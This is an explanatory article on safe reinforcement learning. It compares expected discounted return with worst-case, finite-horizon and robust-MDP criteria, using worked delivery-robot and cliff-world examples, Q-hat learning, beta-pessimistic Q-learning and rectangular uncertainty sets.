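# Worst-case and finite-horizon evaluation of actions in safe reinforcement learning, compared with expected infinite-horizon return

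## Expected infinite-horizon return and what it hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that the designer assigns to events, such as a few points for delivering a parcel or a loss of points for a collision. Because an action can have consequences much later, it is usually scored by the expected, or average, sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

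Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a mistake can wreck a machine or hurt someone. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise the expected return where it also matters that the system performs reasonably or respects safety constraints. Some researchers go further and change how actions are scored. They may judge an action by the worst outcome that could follow it, or count only what follows within a limited number of steps. Understanding either approach requires first understanding the expected return it departs from.

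### States, actions and return

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). At each step the agent observes a state s, a description of its situation, and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

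The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinking each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has an infinite return, and so does one that earns 2, so their returns don't distinguish them. With a discount factor γ below 1, earning 1 point per step forever gives a return of 1/(1−γ). The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where the expectation is the average over all possible runs under that policy.

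The same quantity, 1/(1−γ), is a rule of thumb for the agent's effective horizon, or how far ahead it looks. This is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining share of the total weight is at most some tolerance η. That share is γ^H after H steps, so a tolerance of 1% at γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 459 steps.

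Developers use the same kind of training for language models. They fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then adjust the language model to raise the expected score of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual setup as a single step, with the prompt as the state, the whole answer as the action and no discounting.

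### Action values and how an agent learns them

To choose between actions, the agent needs a score for each. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The return from now is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and action values inherit this structure. For the best possible policy they satisfy the Bellman equation:

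Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the equation with a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. The robot earns 1 point per can and loses 3 points if its battery goes flat, because someone has to rescue and recharge it. Suppose a search brings 2 cans on average, a wait brings 1, and γ is 0.9. A search on a high battery leaves it low one time in ten, and a search on a low battery drains it one time in twenty. Solving the equations gives expected returns from a low battery of 17.98 for searching, 17.18 for waiting and 17.14 for recharging. The optimal robot therefore never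 chooses to recharge, and searches until its battery dies and someone rescues it. This policy is sensible when a rescue loses only 3 points, but it shows that an optimal policy can still include failures.

Solving the equation directly requires the probabilities P. Q-learning does without them. After each step the agent moves its stored estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

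Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The proof assumes a table with one entry per state and action, so it doesn't cover the neural networks that now usually replace the table.

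### Why this objective became standard

Much of the appeal of expected return is computational. The average over every possible future can be found by averaging within each next state and then averaging the results. Most other summaries cannot be computed this way. Suppose there are three equally likely rooms, each with three equally likely payoffs. The first two rooms each have payoffs of 0, 0 and 9, and the third has 9, 9 and 9. The room averages are 3, 3 and 9, and their average, 5, is also the average of all nine payoffs. The room medians are 0, 0 and 9, and their median is 0, but the median of all nine payoffs is 9. An agent that stores one number per state can therefore work backwards through time with averages but not with medians.

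In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied which summaries of the return an agent can optimise exactly by working backward in this way, in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They proved that, among summaries that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, only the average and the exponential utilities qualify. An exponential utility has the form (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)] and gives bad outcomes extra weight when λ is negative. Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, does not qualify. With discounting, the exponential utilities no longer qualify either. The theorem does not cover the minimum, which is not continuous because a new outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance can lower it sharply. The minimum does nest, though, since the lowest of the rooms' lowest payoffs is the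 lowest of all nine. This property makes possible the worst-case counterpart of Q-learning that Heger introduced in 1994.

Discounted averages also lead to a single table of action values. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, states that the Bellman update is a contraction when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Applying the update to any two tables therefore multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, two guesses that start 100 points apart are less than 1 point apart after 44 updates. The update leaves only one table unchanged, and every starting guess converges to it.

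Finally, the agent can act optimally without remembering the past or tracking time. Watkins and Dayan rely on a classical result that at least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Constant discounting matters here because each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, whether the agent is at step 3 or step 3,000, so the future from a given state always looks the same. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that other discount schedules, if measured from the agent's current step, make the agent inconsistent, so that it drops earlier plans even though nothing unexpected has happened. Marthe and colleagues describe a similar problem for exponential utilities under discounting, where an exact method uses a different utility at each step, so the resulting policy depends on the time step.

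None of this shows that the person responsible for a robot should judge it by its average return. Sutton and Barto's broader "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be well described as maximising the expected sum of some reward. If that is true, unsafe behaviour is the fault of badly chosen rewards, not of averaging. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, they list aims that a discounted sum cannot express, including steady performance and a good worst case, and note that attempts to build such aims into the reward often require a larger state.

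### What the average hides

A delivery robot can take a long route, which earns 4 points for certain, or a shortcut, which earns 10 points immediately but has a 1% chance of an accident that loses 500. The shortcut's expected return is 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it, even though its worst outcome is 10 − 500 = −490.

Each delivery by the shortcut returns either 10 or −490, never the average of 5. García and Fernández call the standard objective "risk-neutral" because it ignores the variance of the return and everything else about its distribution except the mean, so maximizing it need not avoid rare, large losses. Whether this matters depends on who bears those losses. A company making 1,000 deliveries can expect about 5,000 points from the shortcut, with around ten accidents, and 4,000 from the long way. If it can pay for ten accidents, the average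 is a good basis for choosing a route. For the owner of one irreplaceable robot, the relevant figure is the 63% chance of at least one accident in 100 trips. The average can still identify the better route in that case, but only if the 500 points lost in an accident already include everything the robot would have earned later.

The verdict is also fragile, because it flips if the chance of an accident is above 1.2% instead of 1%, or if the penalty for one is more than 600. A designer may well not know either number that precisely, and the agent may not find out in time. A robot that has taken the shortcut 100 times has a 37% chance of never having had an accident, in which case its estimate of the shortcut's value is 10. If it learns with a constant α of 0.1, one accident then lowers the estimate from 10 to −40, and it takes 21 trips without another to bring it back above 4. The shrinking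 learning rates in Watkins and Dayan's theorem average out such swings, but only over many accidents.

Raising the penalty for disasters makes the average favour the shortcut in fewer cases, but no finite penalty rules it out. If the penalty for an accident is L points, the average favours the shortcut whenever the chance of an accident is below 6/L. Some people will find that reasonable, since everyday life involves tiny risks of terrible outcomes, but it won't satisfy those who want a guarantee.

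### What discounting hides

Now let the chance of the accident be 2%. If the loss comes at once, the shortcut's expected return is 10 − 0.02 × 500 = 0, which is less than the 4 points available without it. Suppose instead that the shortcut damages a bearing, and the 500-point failure comes d steps later. At γ = 0.99, the shortcut's expected return is then 10 − 10 × 0.99^d.

| Steps until the loss | Shortcut | Long way | Choice |
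|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4 | Long way |
| 10 | 0.96 | 4 | Long way |
| 50 | 3.95 | 4 | Long way |
| 51 | 4.01 | 4 | Shortcut |
| 100 | 6.34 | 4 | Shortcut |

When the accident is 51 or more steps away, the agent takes the shortcut, although the accident is as likely and as severe as before. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, 51 steps is about five seconds. Even a certain loss of 500 becomes acceptable to the agent once it is 441 steps, or 44 seconds, away. The 51-step threshold for the 2% risk is within the nominal horizon of 100 steps, so a designer who reads "effective horizon 100" as "the agent takes the next 100 steps seriously" will be wrong about this case.

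This weighting is sometimes correct. If every step carries an independent 1% chance that the run ends for unrelated reasons, a loss 51 steps away is only about 60% as likely to occur, and γ = 0.99 describes that exactly. Discounting money is also justified because money earns interest. Neither justification applies to a robot that will certainly still be running in a minute, or to an injury. Often γ is used mainly to keep the sum finite and the learning stable, and its effect on delayed harm is then unintended.

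Raising γ to 0.999 helps by moving the crossover from 51 steps to 511, while lowering it to 0.9 moves the crossover to 5. But *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. A higher γ also requires more computation. By the contraction argument, cutting an error a hundredfold can take 44 rounds of updates at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

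### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Proposals for a safer score change different parts of the standard one, and researchers use "worst case" to describe more than one of these changes.

- From the average outcome to the worst. The agent still adds up rewards along each run, but scores a policy by its lowest possible return. "Worst" may range over bad luck in a known world or, in the robust problems that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe, over a set of possible worlds, with luck still averaged inside each.
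- From the sum over time to the worst moment. The agent scores each run by its lowest point, so that later gains cannot make up for an earlier disaster. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, draw a parallel line for safety constraints, between limits on expected total cost and limits that must hold at every step.
- From an endless horizon to a short one. The agent ignores everything after a fixed number of steps.

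These changes are independent, so there are eight possible scores. In the earlier example of the robot with a 1% risk, suppose the loss arrives 20 steps after the shortcut. Both routes give their reward on the first step, every other step gives 0 apart from the loss, and there is no discounting.

| Outcomes | Over time | Horizon | Shortcut | Long way | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum | Endless | 5 | 4 | Shortcut |
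| Worst | Sum | Endless | −490 | 4 | Long way |
| Average | Worst moment | Endless | −5 | 0 | Long way |
| Worst | Worst moment | Endless | −500 | 0 | Long way |
| Average | Sum | 10 steps | 10 | 4 | Shortcut |
| Worst | Sum | 10 steps | 10 | 4 | Shortcut |
| Average | Worst moment | 10 steps | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Worst | Worst moment | 10 steps | 0 | 0 | Tie |

A worst-case score is therefore not necessarily cautious. Over 10 steps it favors the shortcut by a wider margin than expected infinite-horizon return does, because the accident happens after those 10 steps. A score that averages over outcomes can be cautious. The average in the third row favors avoiding the shortcut, since the 10 points can no longer offset the loss.

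Combining the changes takes care because the order of operations starts to matter. Tang and colleagues note that taking the expectation before or after a discounted sum gives the same result, but that this does not generally hold for other ways of aggregating rewards. Suppose the 1% accident is equally likely to fall on any of five later steps. The average reward on each of those steps is −1, so the lowest average reward at any step is −1, whereas the average of each run's lowest reward is still −5. An algorithm that computes the first when its designer intended the second will understate the danger fivefold. With sums, both orders give 5.

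Tang and colleagues also tested the second change, keeping the rewards fixed and altering only how the agent aggregates them over time. In a simulated lunar landing, agents that maximised the discounted sum learned a smooth, fuel-saving descent. Those that maximised the lowest single reward came down more cautiously and avoided sudden changes of thrust, which made crashes less likely. A third kind of agent maximised the sum of the rewards minus their variance. Landing produces a large positive reward and crashing a large negative one, and both increase the variance, so this agent avoided both and stayed in the air until the simulator ended the mission.

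## Scoring an action by its worst possible outcome

The simplest way to make an agent take rare disasters seriously is to stop averaging. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and proposed the minimax criterion from decision theory instead. The agent scores each policy by the lowest return that can occur under it and picks the policy whose lowest return is highest:

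choose π to maximise min G(w), over all runs w that can occur under π

Here G(w) is the return along run w. The name "minimax" fits Heger's version, which uses costs instead of rewards, so the agent minimises the maximum cost.

García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example, in which an agent in a world of three states chooses between two policies, π and μ.

| Policy | Average return | Lowest return |
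|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The term 2γ is the same everywhere, so discounting doesn't affect the choice. Expected return favours π by 1 point. The worst-case criterion favours μ, because π can end 266 points lower. Many people would also choose μ here, since it avoids a possible shortfall of 266 points and gives up only 1 point on average. But the criterion would still select μ if π averaged a million points, as long as π's lowest return stayed at 44 + 2γ.

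### How Q̂-learning works

Worst-case action values satisfy their own version of the Bellman equation:

Q̂*(s, a) = min [r + γ max Q̂*(s′, a′)]

The minimum is over every reward and next state that can follow action a in state s, however unlikely. The maximum remains because the agent picks its own next action. The calculation is the same as for a game in which the agent moves and an opponent then chooses the reward and next state. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, treat ordinary decision processes, two-player games and worst-case problems as special cases of one model, and show that many of the standard theoretical results hold for all of them. One reason is that taking a minimum, like taking an average, never widens the largest gap between two tables of values, so the update is still a contraction when γ is below 1.

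Heger's learning rule, Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), needs no model of the world. The agent takes action a, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and looks up the best value it has stored for s′. It then keeps the lower of its old estimate and the new figure:

Q̂(s, a) ← min [Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

In the delivery robot example, the long way earns 4 points and the shortcut earns 10, but the shortcut has a 1% chance of an accident that loses 500. Each delivery ends the run, so there is no next-state value to add. The values of both actions start at 20.

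| Trip | What happens | Return | Q̂ of shortcut | Q̂ of long way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | Shortcut, no accident | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | Long way | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | Shortcut, accident | −490 | −490 | 4 |
| 4 | Shortcut, no accident | 10 | −490 | 4 |

The accident would usually happen much later than the third trip, but whenever it happens, a single accident lowers the Q̂-learning estimate to −490, and no number of good trips can raise it again. With ordinary Q-learning, the estimate recovers after enough good trips.

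Because estimates can only fall, they have to start at or above the true worst-case values. If both had started at −600, nothing in the table, including the accident, would have changed them, and the robot would never have learned to tell the routes apart. A safe starting value for an endless task is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 1,000 for rewards of up to 10 at γ = 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't need high starting values, but they can help it explore. Even-Dar and Mansour (2001) proved in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* that, with sufficiently high starting values, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value learns a near-optimal policy.

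High starting values make an unfinished table too optimistic, which is a drawback for safety. García and Fernández describe the Q̂ value as essentially a lower bound on value, but this is true only once learning has finished. Until the first accident, the robot rates the shortcut at 10 and prefers it. Delayed losses take even longer to learn. Suppose the accident damages a bearing, which fails one step later at a loss of 500, and that uneventful trips have already lowered the shortcut's value to 10. The first time the bearing is damaged, the damaged state still has its starting value of 20, so the agent calculates 10 + 0.99 × 20 = 29.8 for the shortcut and keeps the lower value of 10. The failure then lowers the value of the damaged state to −500. Only a second damaged bearing lowers the shortcut's value to 10 − 495 = −485. At a 1% risk, that takes 200 shortcut trips on average. A loss ten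 steps away would take eleven accidents, unless the agent stores its runs and replays them backwards.

The same one-way rule makes a single false reading permanent. Suppose a faulty sensor once records −5,000 on the long way. A Q̂-learning robot will then always take the shortcut, because −490 is better than −5,000, so a rule adopted for safety keeps it on the dangerous route. Ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 would return to within one point of the correct value after about 60 normal trips. Q̂-learning would also keep its old value for the shortcut even after someone repaired it. Replacing the table with a neural network adds approximation errors. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) analyses the resulting loss for both criteria.

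### The argument for the criterion

The case for judging by the worst outcome has three premises:

1. Some losses cannot be made good.
2. Nobody knows the probabilities of rare events well.
3. Designers can nevertheless list the bad outcomes.

By this argument, if all three are true, the agent should ignore the unreliable probabilities and choose the action whose worst listed outcome is least bad.

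**Some losses are permanent**, such as a death or the wreck of a robot that nobody can replace. Expected return can take this permanence into account. Suppose an accident carries no penalty but destroys the robot, which would otherwise make deliveries forever, with γ = 0.99. The long way is then worth 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 points. The shortcut is worth 10/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 503, at a 1% risk per trip, but only 336 at a 2% risk. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore take the shortcut at the lower risk and give it up at the higher one, just to protect its future rewards.

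*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) reports caution of this kind in an ordinary Q-learning agent given no information about its environment's dynamics. Each run ended if the agent entered a catastrophic state. After 500,000 runs, the agent played safe in one region and weighted losses more heavily than gains, although its objective was still the expected return. It gambled in another region, called the "hail Mary" region.

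The permanence of a loss is therefore a reason to count it in full, but not to ignore how likely it is. Justifying the worst-case criterion requires the much stronger claim that no gain can outweigh even the smallest chance of the loss.

The probabilities of rare events are usually not well known. To be 95% confident that the chance of an accident is below 1.2%, the point at which the average stops favouring the shortcut, the robot's owner needs about 250 trips without an accident. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the owner needs about 3 million. Law (2005) explains in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that economists separate decisions under risk, where outcomes have a known probability distribution, from decisions under uncertainty, where one can assume nothing about the distribution. The worst-case criterion is meant for decisions under uncertainty.

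Most designers have partial knowledge of the probabilities. Someone who can't say whether the chance of an accident is 0.5% or 2% can still say that it isn't 50%, but the worst-case criterion ignores this knowledge. The designer can instead calculate the average using the least favourable of the plausible probabilities. At 2% the shortcut averages 0, so the robot takes the long way without treating an accident as certain. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines a similar agent, which considers only its most credible models of the world, covering for instance 95% of its belief, and maximises expected reward under the worst of them. The worst-case criterion also requires knowing which outcomes have zero probability, which is especially hard to establish because no number of trips can show that an accident is impossible rather than very rare.

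Designers can list the bad outcomes, but Q̂-learning uses only outcomes the agent has already experienced, so it misses any danger that has not yet occurred. One remedy is to let the agent have accidents in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Low Probability High Impact Risks* (2019) describes a system that seeks out dangerous actions as well as rewarding ones during simulated training, then uses what it has learned to avoid risks at run time. This helps with any danger the simulator contains, so the dangers covered depend on whoever built the simulator.

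The list of possible outcomes can also be too long. If it is complete for a small, well-understood machine, the worst-case value is a guarantee for every run, which an average never is. But the criterion gives little basis for choosing between actions when the list contains everything physically possible.

### Where the worst case misleads

Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a lorry crushes the robot on the long way, at the same loss of 500. The worst outcome of the long way is then 4 − 500 = −496, against −490 for the shortcut. Under the worst-case criterion, the robot takes the shortcut because its worst outcome is 6 points better, even though an accident there is 10,000 times as likely. If a crash also cancelled the payment for the delivery, both routes would have a worst outcome of −500 and the criterion would rank them equally.

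Scoring an action by its worst possible outcome often fails to distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. Engineers commonly model the noise in a motor or sensor with a bell curve, which gives errors of any size some probability above zero. In such a model, a robot can slip over a cliff from any distance. A route ten metres from the edge therefore has the same worst outcome as one ten centimetres from it, and gets the same score.

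Gaskett demonstrated the problem in 2003 by testing Q̂-learning in a cliff world, a grid in which an agent has to walk to a goal without falling off an edge and its moves can go wrong at random. According to Law's account, an agent that always took the action with the highest stored value learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square. The worst-case criterion assumed that the agent would fall anyway, and jumping at once avoided the penalties for the few steps before the fall. For illustration, suppose each step earns −1, a fall earns −100 and ends the run, and there is no discounting. Jumping at once returns −100. Walking three steps and then slipping returns −103, so the worst case for walking is at least that bad.

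When the agent instead took a random action now and then, it learned a path very close to the edge. Law doesn't explain why, but one would expect this if the agent could fall on any path, because keeping away from the edge would then add steps without any benefit. García and Fernández summarize Gaskett's finding as showing that pessimism can do more harm than good.

Minimax pessimism can be sensible even without an adversary, so Gaskett's conclusion, as Law reports it, that it suits only games against an adversary goes a little too far. Heger's example has no adversary, and the criterion works well there because one policy rules out the bad outcome and gives up only 1 point. It works badly in the cliff world because nothing the agent can do rules out a fall.

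Even when an action does rule out the worst outcome, choosing it can mean giving up far too much reward. For example, a new route might earn 10,000 points, with a one-in-a-billion chance of then losing all of them. Its average is almost exactly 10,000, but its worst outcome is 0, so the criterion ranks it below the old long way, which earns a certain 4 points. The criterion becomes more extreme over many deliveries because it scores each one by its worst outcome. For endless trips by the original shortcut at γ = 0.99, the worst-case value is −490/(1 − 0.99) = −49,000. This is the score for an accident on every trip, although the chance of even five in a row is one in ten billion.

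A defender can reply that one-in-a-billion events do happen to large fleets. If a million robots each used the new route 1,000 times a day, they would have about one such loss a day. They would also earn about 10 trillion points a day, so the route is still a good one even though a loss is close to certain. The reply works only if the loss is something like a death, which points can't make up for. The argument then depends on the claim that no gain outweighs the loss, rather than on probability. Anyone who accepts that claim for one death in a billion trips must also accept it for the long way, with its lorries.

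Law also objects that when a method alters the action values, they no longer show what an action is worth in the long run. The agent would store a value of −490 for the shortcut whether accidents happened on 1% of trips or 99%. An owner who later wanted to weigh the risk against the earnings could not get either figure from the table. The agent could also keep an ordinary table, but this would double the storage needed.

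### Softer versions

Heger's own remedy was to ignore outcomes below a chosen probability, α (not the learning rate). As García and Fernández describe it, the α-value of a policy is a floor set so that returns below it have a total probability of less than α. The agent maximises this floor. With the lorry included, the two routes score as follows:

| α | Shortcut | Long way | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
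| 0 (nothing ignored) | −490 | −496 | Shortcut |
| 0.1% | −490 | 4 | Long way |
| 2% | 10 | 4 | Shortcut |

A small α excludes the lorry and gives the sensible answer, but the agent must again know roughly how likely accidents are, which the worst-case criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. The value of the shortcut also jumps from −490 to 10 as α passes 1%, and it would jump to the same 10 if the accident lost 5 million points instead of 500. Conditional value-at-risk avoids this by averaging over the worst outcomes instead of discarding them. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) study learning under such graded measures of risk in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

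The threshold also has to apply to the right stretch of time. If α is 2% for each trip, the robot ignores the risk of an accident on every trip, although it will probably have one over 100 trips. Applying α to all 100 trips together would make the robot take that risk into account. But the α-value is a quantile, so, as with the median, an agent that stores only one number per state can't calculate it by working backwards from later states.

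Gaskett's alternative, β-pessimistic Q-learning, keeps the learning rate and the averaging of ordinary Q-learning but mixes the best and worst of the next action values:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ((1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′))]

Here α is again the learning rate, and β ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. Law traces the idea to the Hurwicz criterion, a rule from decision theory that scores a choice by a weighted mix of its best and worst outcomes.

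García and Fernández describe β = 1 as the minimax algorithm, but Gaskett's update takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions, as if it might choose the worst one, while Heger's takes it over what chance may do after the agent acts. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) interpret Gaskett's kind of minimum in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*. Their method Q(κ), which they call comparable to Gaskett's, has the same update with κ in place of β, where κ is the probability that an adversary takes control of the agent at the next step.

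Because of this difference, the delivery robot takes the shortcut even at β = 1. An accident on the shortcut happens by chance and ends the run, so there is no next action to be pessimistic about. The learning rate averages good and bad trips as usual, and the shortcut's value settles around 5 for any β.

The method does protect against places where one wrong move is disastrous. Suppose an agent can take a road along a ledge or a wide road. On the ledge, the best next move is worth 10 and the worst −490. On the wide road, the best is worth 4 and the worst 3. At β = 0.1, without discounting, the ledge scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 490 = −40 and the wide road scores 3.9. Any β above about 0.012 keeps the agent off the ledge.

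Gaskett found that with β = 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic in the cliff world as under Q̂-learning, although it reached the goal in some cases. A β of 0.5 is more pessimistic than it sounds because the agent applies it at every step. If the agent loses control with probability β at each step, its chance of getting through ten steps without a lapse is 0.1% at β = 0.5, 35% at β = 0.1, and 90% at β = 0.01.

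Klima and colleagues used smaller values of κ and got better results. They proved that Q(κ) converges for any fixed κ, and that it converges to the ordinary optimal values if κ shrinks to zero. They tested it in a cliff world and in a "puddle world", a grid where two agents steer one robot around puddles. Agents lost 1 point per step and 100 points for falling off the cliff or entering a puddle, which also sent the robot back to the start. After training without attacks, the agents faced an adversary that took over with a probability between 0.1% and 20% in each state. They set κ to the true probability. In the puddle world, Q(κ) did better than ordinary Q-learning and the other standard methods across the whole range. In the cliff world, which has few safe routes, its advantage was smaller and some standard methods did about as well.

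At κ = 0.001, the puddle-world robot learned a path as short as the one from ordinary Q-learning but further from the puddles. The adversary in these tests matched the one assumed in the update, which favours the method. But Klima and colleagues also tested what happens when the designer has the probability of attack wrong, by fixing κ at 0.1 and varying the true rate around it. Q(κ) still beat all the standard methods in the puddle world.

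## Worst cases over uncertain models

The owner of a delivery robot can lose points on the shortcut by correctly believing that 1% of trips end in an accident but having an unlucky week, or by believing the rate is 1% when it is actually 3%. Bad luck tends to even out over many trips, but the expected loss from a mistaken belief adds up with each trip. Over 1,000 trips, a rate of 3% instead of 1% turns an expected gain of 5,000 points into an expected loss of 5,000.

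Heger's criterion evaluates an action by the worst return that chance could produce. A less pessimistic criterion averages over chance outcomes within each possible model of the environment and takes the worst case only over the models.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model for this is the robust Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and rewards, but in place of one table of transition probabilities it has a set of possible tables, the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the robust expected return of a policy as its lowest expected return under any model in the set. The agent looks for the policy that makes this as high as possible:

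choose π to maximise min E[Σ γ^t r_t], over all models P in the uncertainty set

Suppose the owner knows only that the chance of an accident lies between 0.5% and 3%. The shortcut then averages between 10 − 0.005 × 500 = 7.5 points and 10 − 0.03 × 500 = −5. Its robust value is −5, so the robot takes the long way for a certain 4. Other states of knowledge give other answers:

| Chance of an accident | Least favourable chance | Robust value of shortcut | Choice |
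|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 1% | 5 | Shortcut |
| 0.5% to 1.1% | 1.1% | 4.5 | Shortcut |
| 0.5% to 3% | 3% | −5 | Long way |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 100% | −490 | Long way |

A set with one model gives back the ordinary expected return, and a set with every model gives back Heger's worst case.

For longer runs, the agent needs a version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = min Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

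The minimum is over the probabilities that the uncertainty set allows for action a in state s. The sum remains because the agent still averages over outcomes after the adversary picks the probabilities. Q̂-learning has no such sum because it takes the minimum over single outcomes.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) shows why such an update works when the policy is fixed. Finding the worst probabilities is then an ordinary decision problem with the adversary as the agent. The adversary's action in each state is a choice of probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the original reward. The update is therefore a contraction, as it is for ordinary action values.

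### Why the adversary chooses separately in each state

This argument holds only if the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. Researchers call an uncertainty set with this property s-rectangular, because it is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. If the adversary can also choose separately for each action, the set is (s, a)-rectangular, and the equation above applies.

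Without rectangularity, computing the worst case can be intractable even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which the agent has no choices. The agent moves between n places and earns 1 point whenever it is at home. The adversary sets the probabilities of moving along the permitted roads, but the probabilities of arriving at each place must also add up to 1, so its choices at different places depend on each other. The return reaches its lowest conceivable value only if the adversary sends the agent through every other place exactly once before it comes home. Deciding whether the roads permit such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known fast general solution.

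Rectangularity removes the difficulty but lets the adversary combine conditions that may never occur together in the real world. Suppose the shortcut crosses a slope and then a sandy track, and both always have the same weather. In wet weather the chance of an accident is 1% on the slope and 0.1% on the track, and in dry weather these figures are swapped. The total chance is about 1.1% in either case, the shortcut averages 4.5 points, and the robot should take it. A rectangular adversary can choose wet weather on the slope and dry weather on the track during the same trip. This raises the total to about 2% and lowers the shortcut's value to 0.05, so the robot takes the long way.

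*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) finds that s-rectangular and non-rectangular sets, which restrict the adversary more than (s, a)-rectangular ones, give less conservative values but make the problems harder. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for learning, where narrower, non-rectangular sets are less conservative but have a worse bound on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return.

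With an s-rectangular set, the agent may also have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two actions and γ = 0.5, an agent that always picks the same action cannot guarantee any points, because the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for that action. Picking one action 73% of the time and the other 27% of the time guarantees 0.85 points.

Another example concerns learning. In everyday terms, an agent returns every other step to two doors. One always leads to a room that gives 1 point and the other to an empty room, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it must follow a fixed rule, the best it can do is toss a coin each time, which guarantees 2.37 points at γ = 0.9. An agent that remembers what it found behind the first door guarantees 4.29. If the set of possible worlds also includes every world in which the doors work only with some probability, the guarantee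 falls back to 2.37, because in the worst of these worlds both doors lead to the reward half the time and memory doesn't help. Enlarging the set this way lets the standard methods find an optimal fixed rule, but the guarantee no longer reflects what the agent could gain by learning which world it is in.

### How large the set should be

The main objection to robust methods is that the choice of uncertainty set determines the answer. The robot takes the shortcut if its owner puts the highest plausible chance of an accident at 1.1% and the long way if the owner puts it at 1.3%, whatever the lower limit is.

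A defender can reply that expected return has the same problem in a worse form, since it is equivalent to using an uncertainty set with only one model. The owner can also calculate the accident rate at which the choice changes, 1.2%, without specifying an uncertainty set. When thousands of probabilities are uncertain, though, there is no single threshold.

The stronger reply is that data can fix the size. Grand-Clément sets out the guarantee: if a set built from observations contains the true model with a probability of 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy's real expected return is no lower than its calculated robust value. For the shortcut, standard 95% upper limits on the chance of an accident work out as follows when 1% of the observed trips end in one:

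| Trips observed | Accidents | Upper limit | Robust value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.66% | −13.3 | Long way |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.69% | 1.55 | Long way |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.18% | 4.10 | Shortcut |

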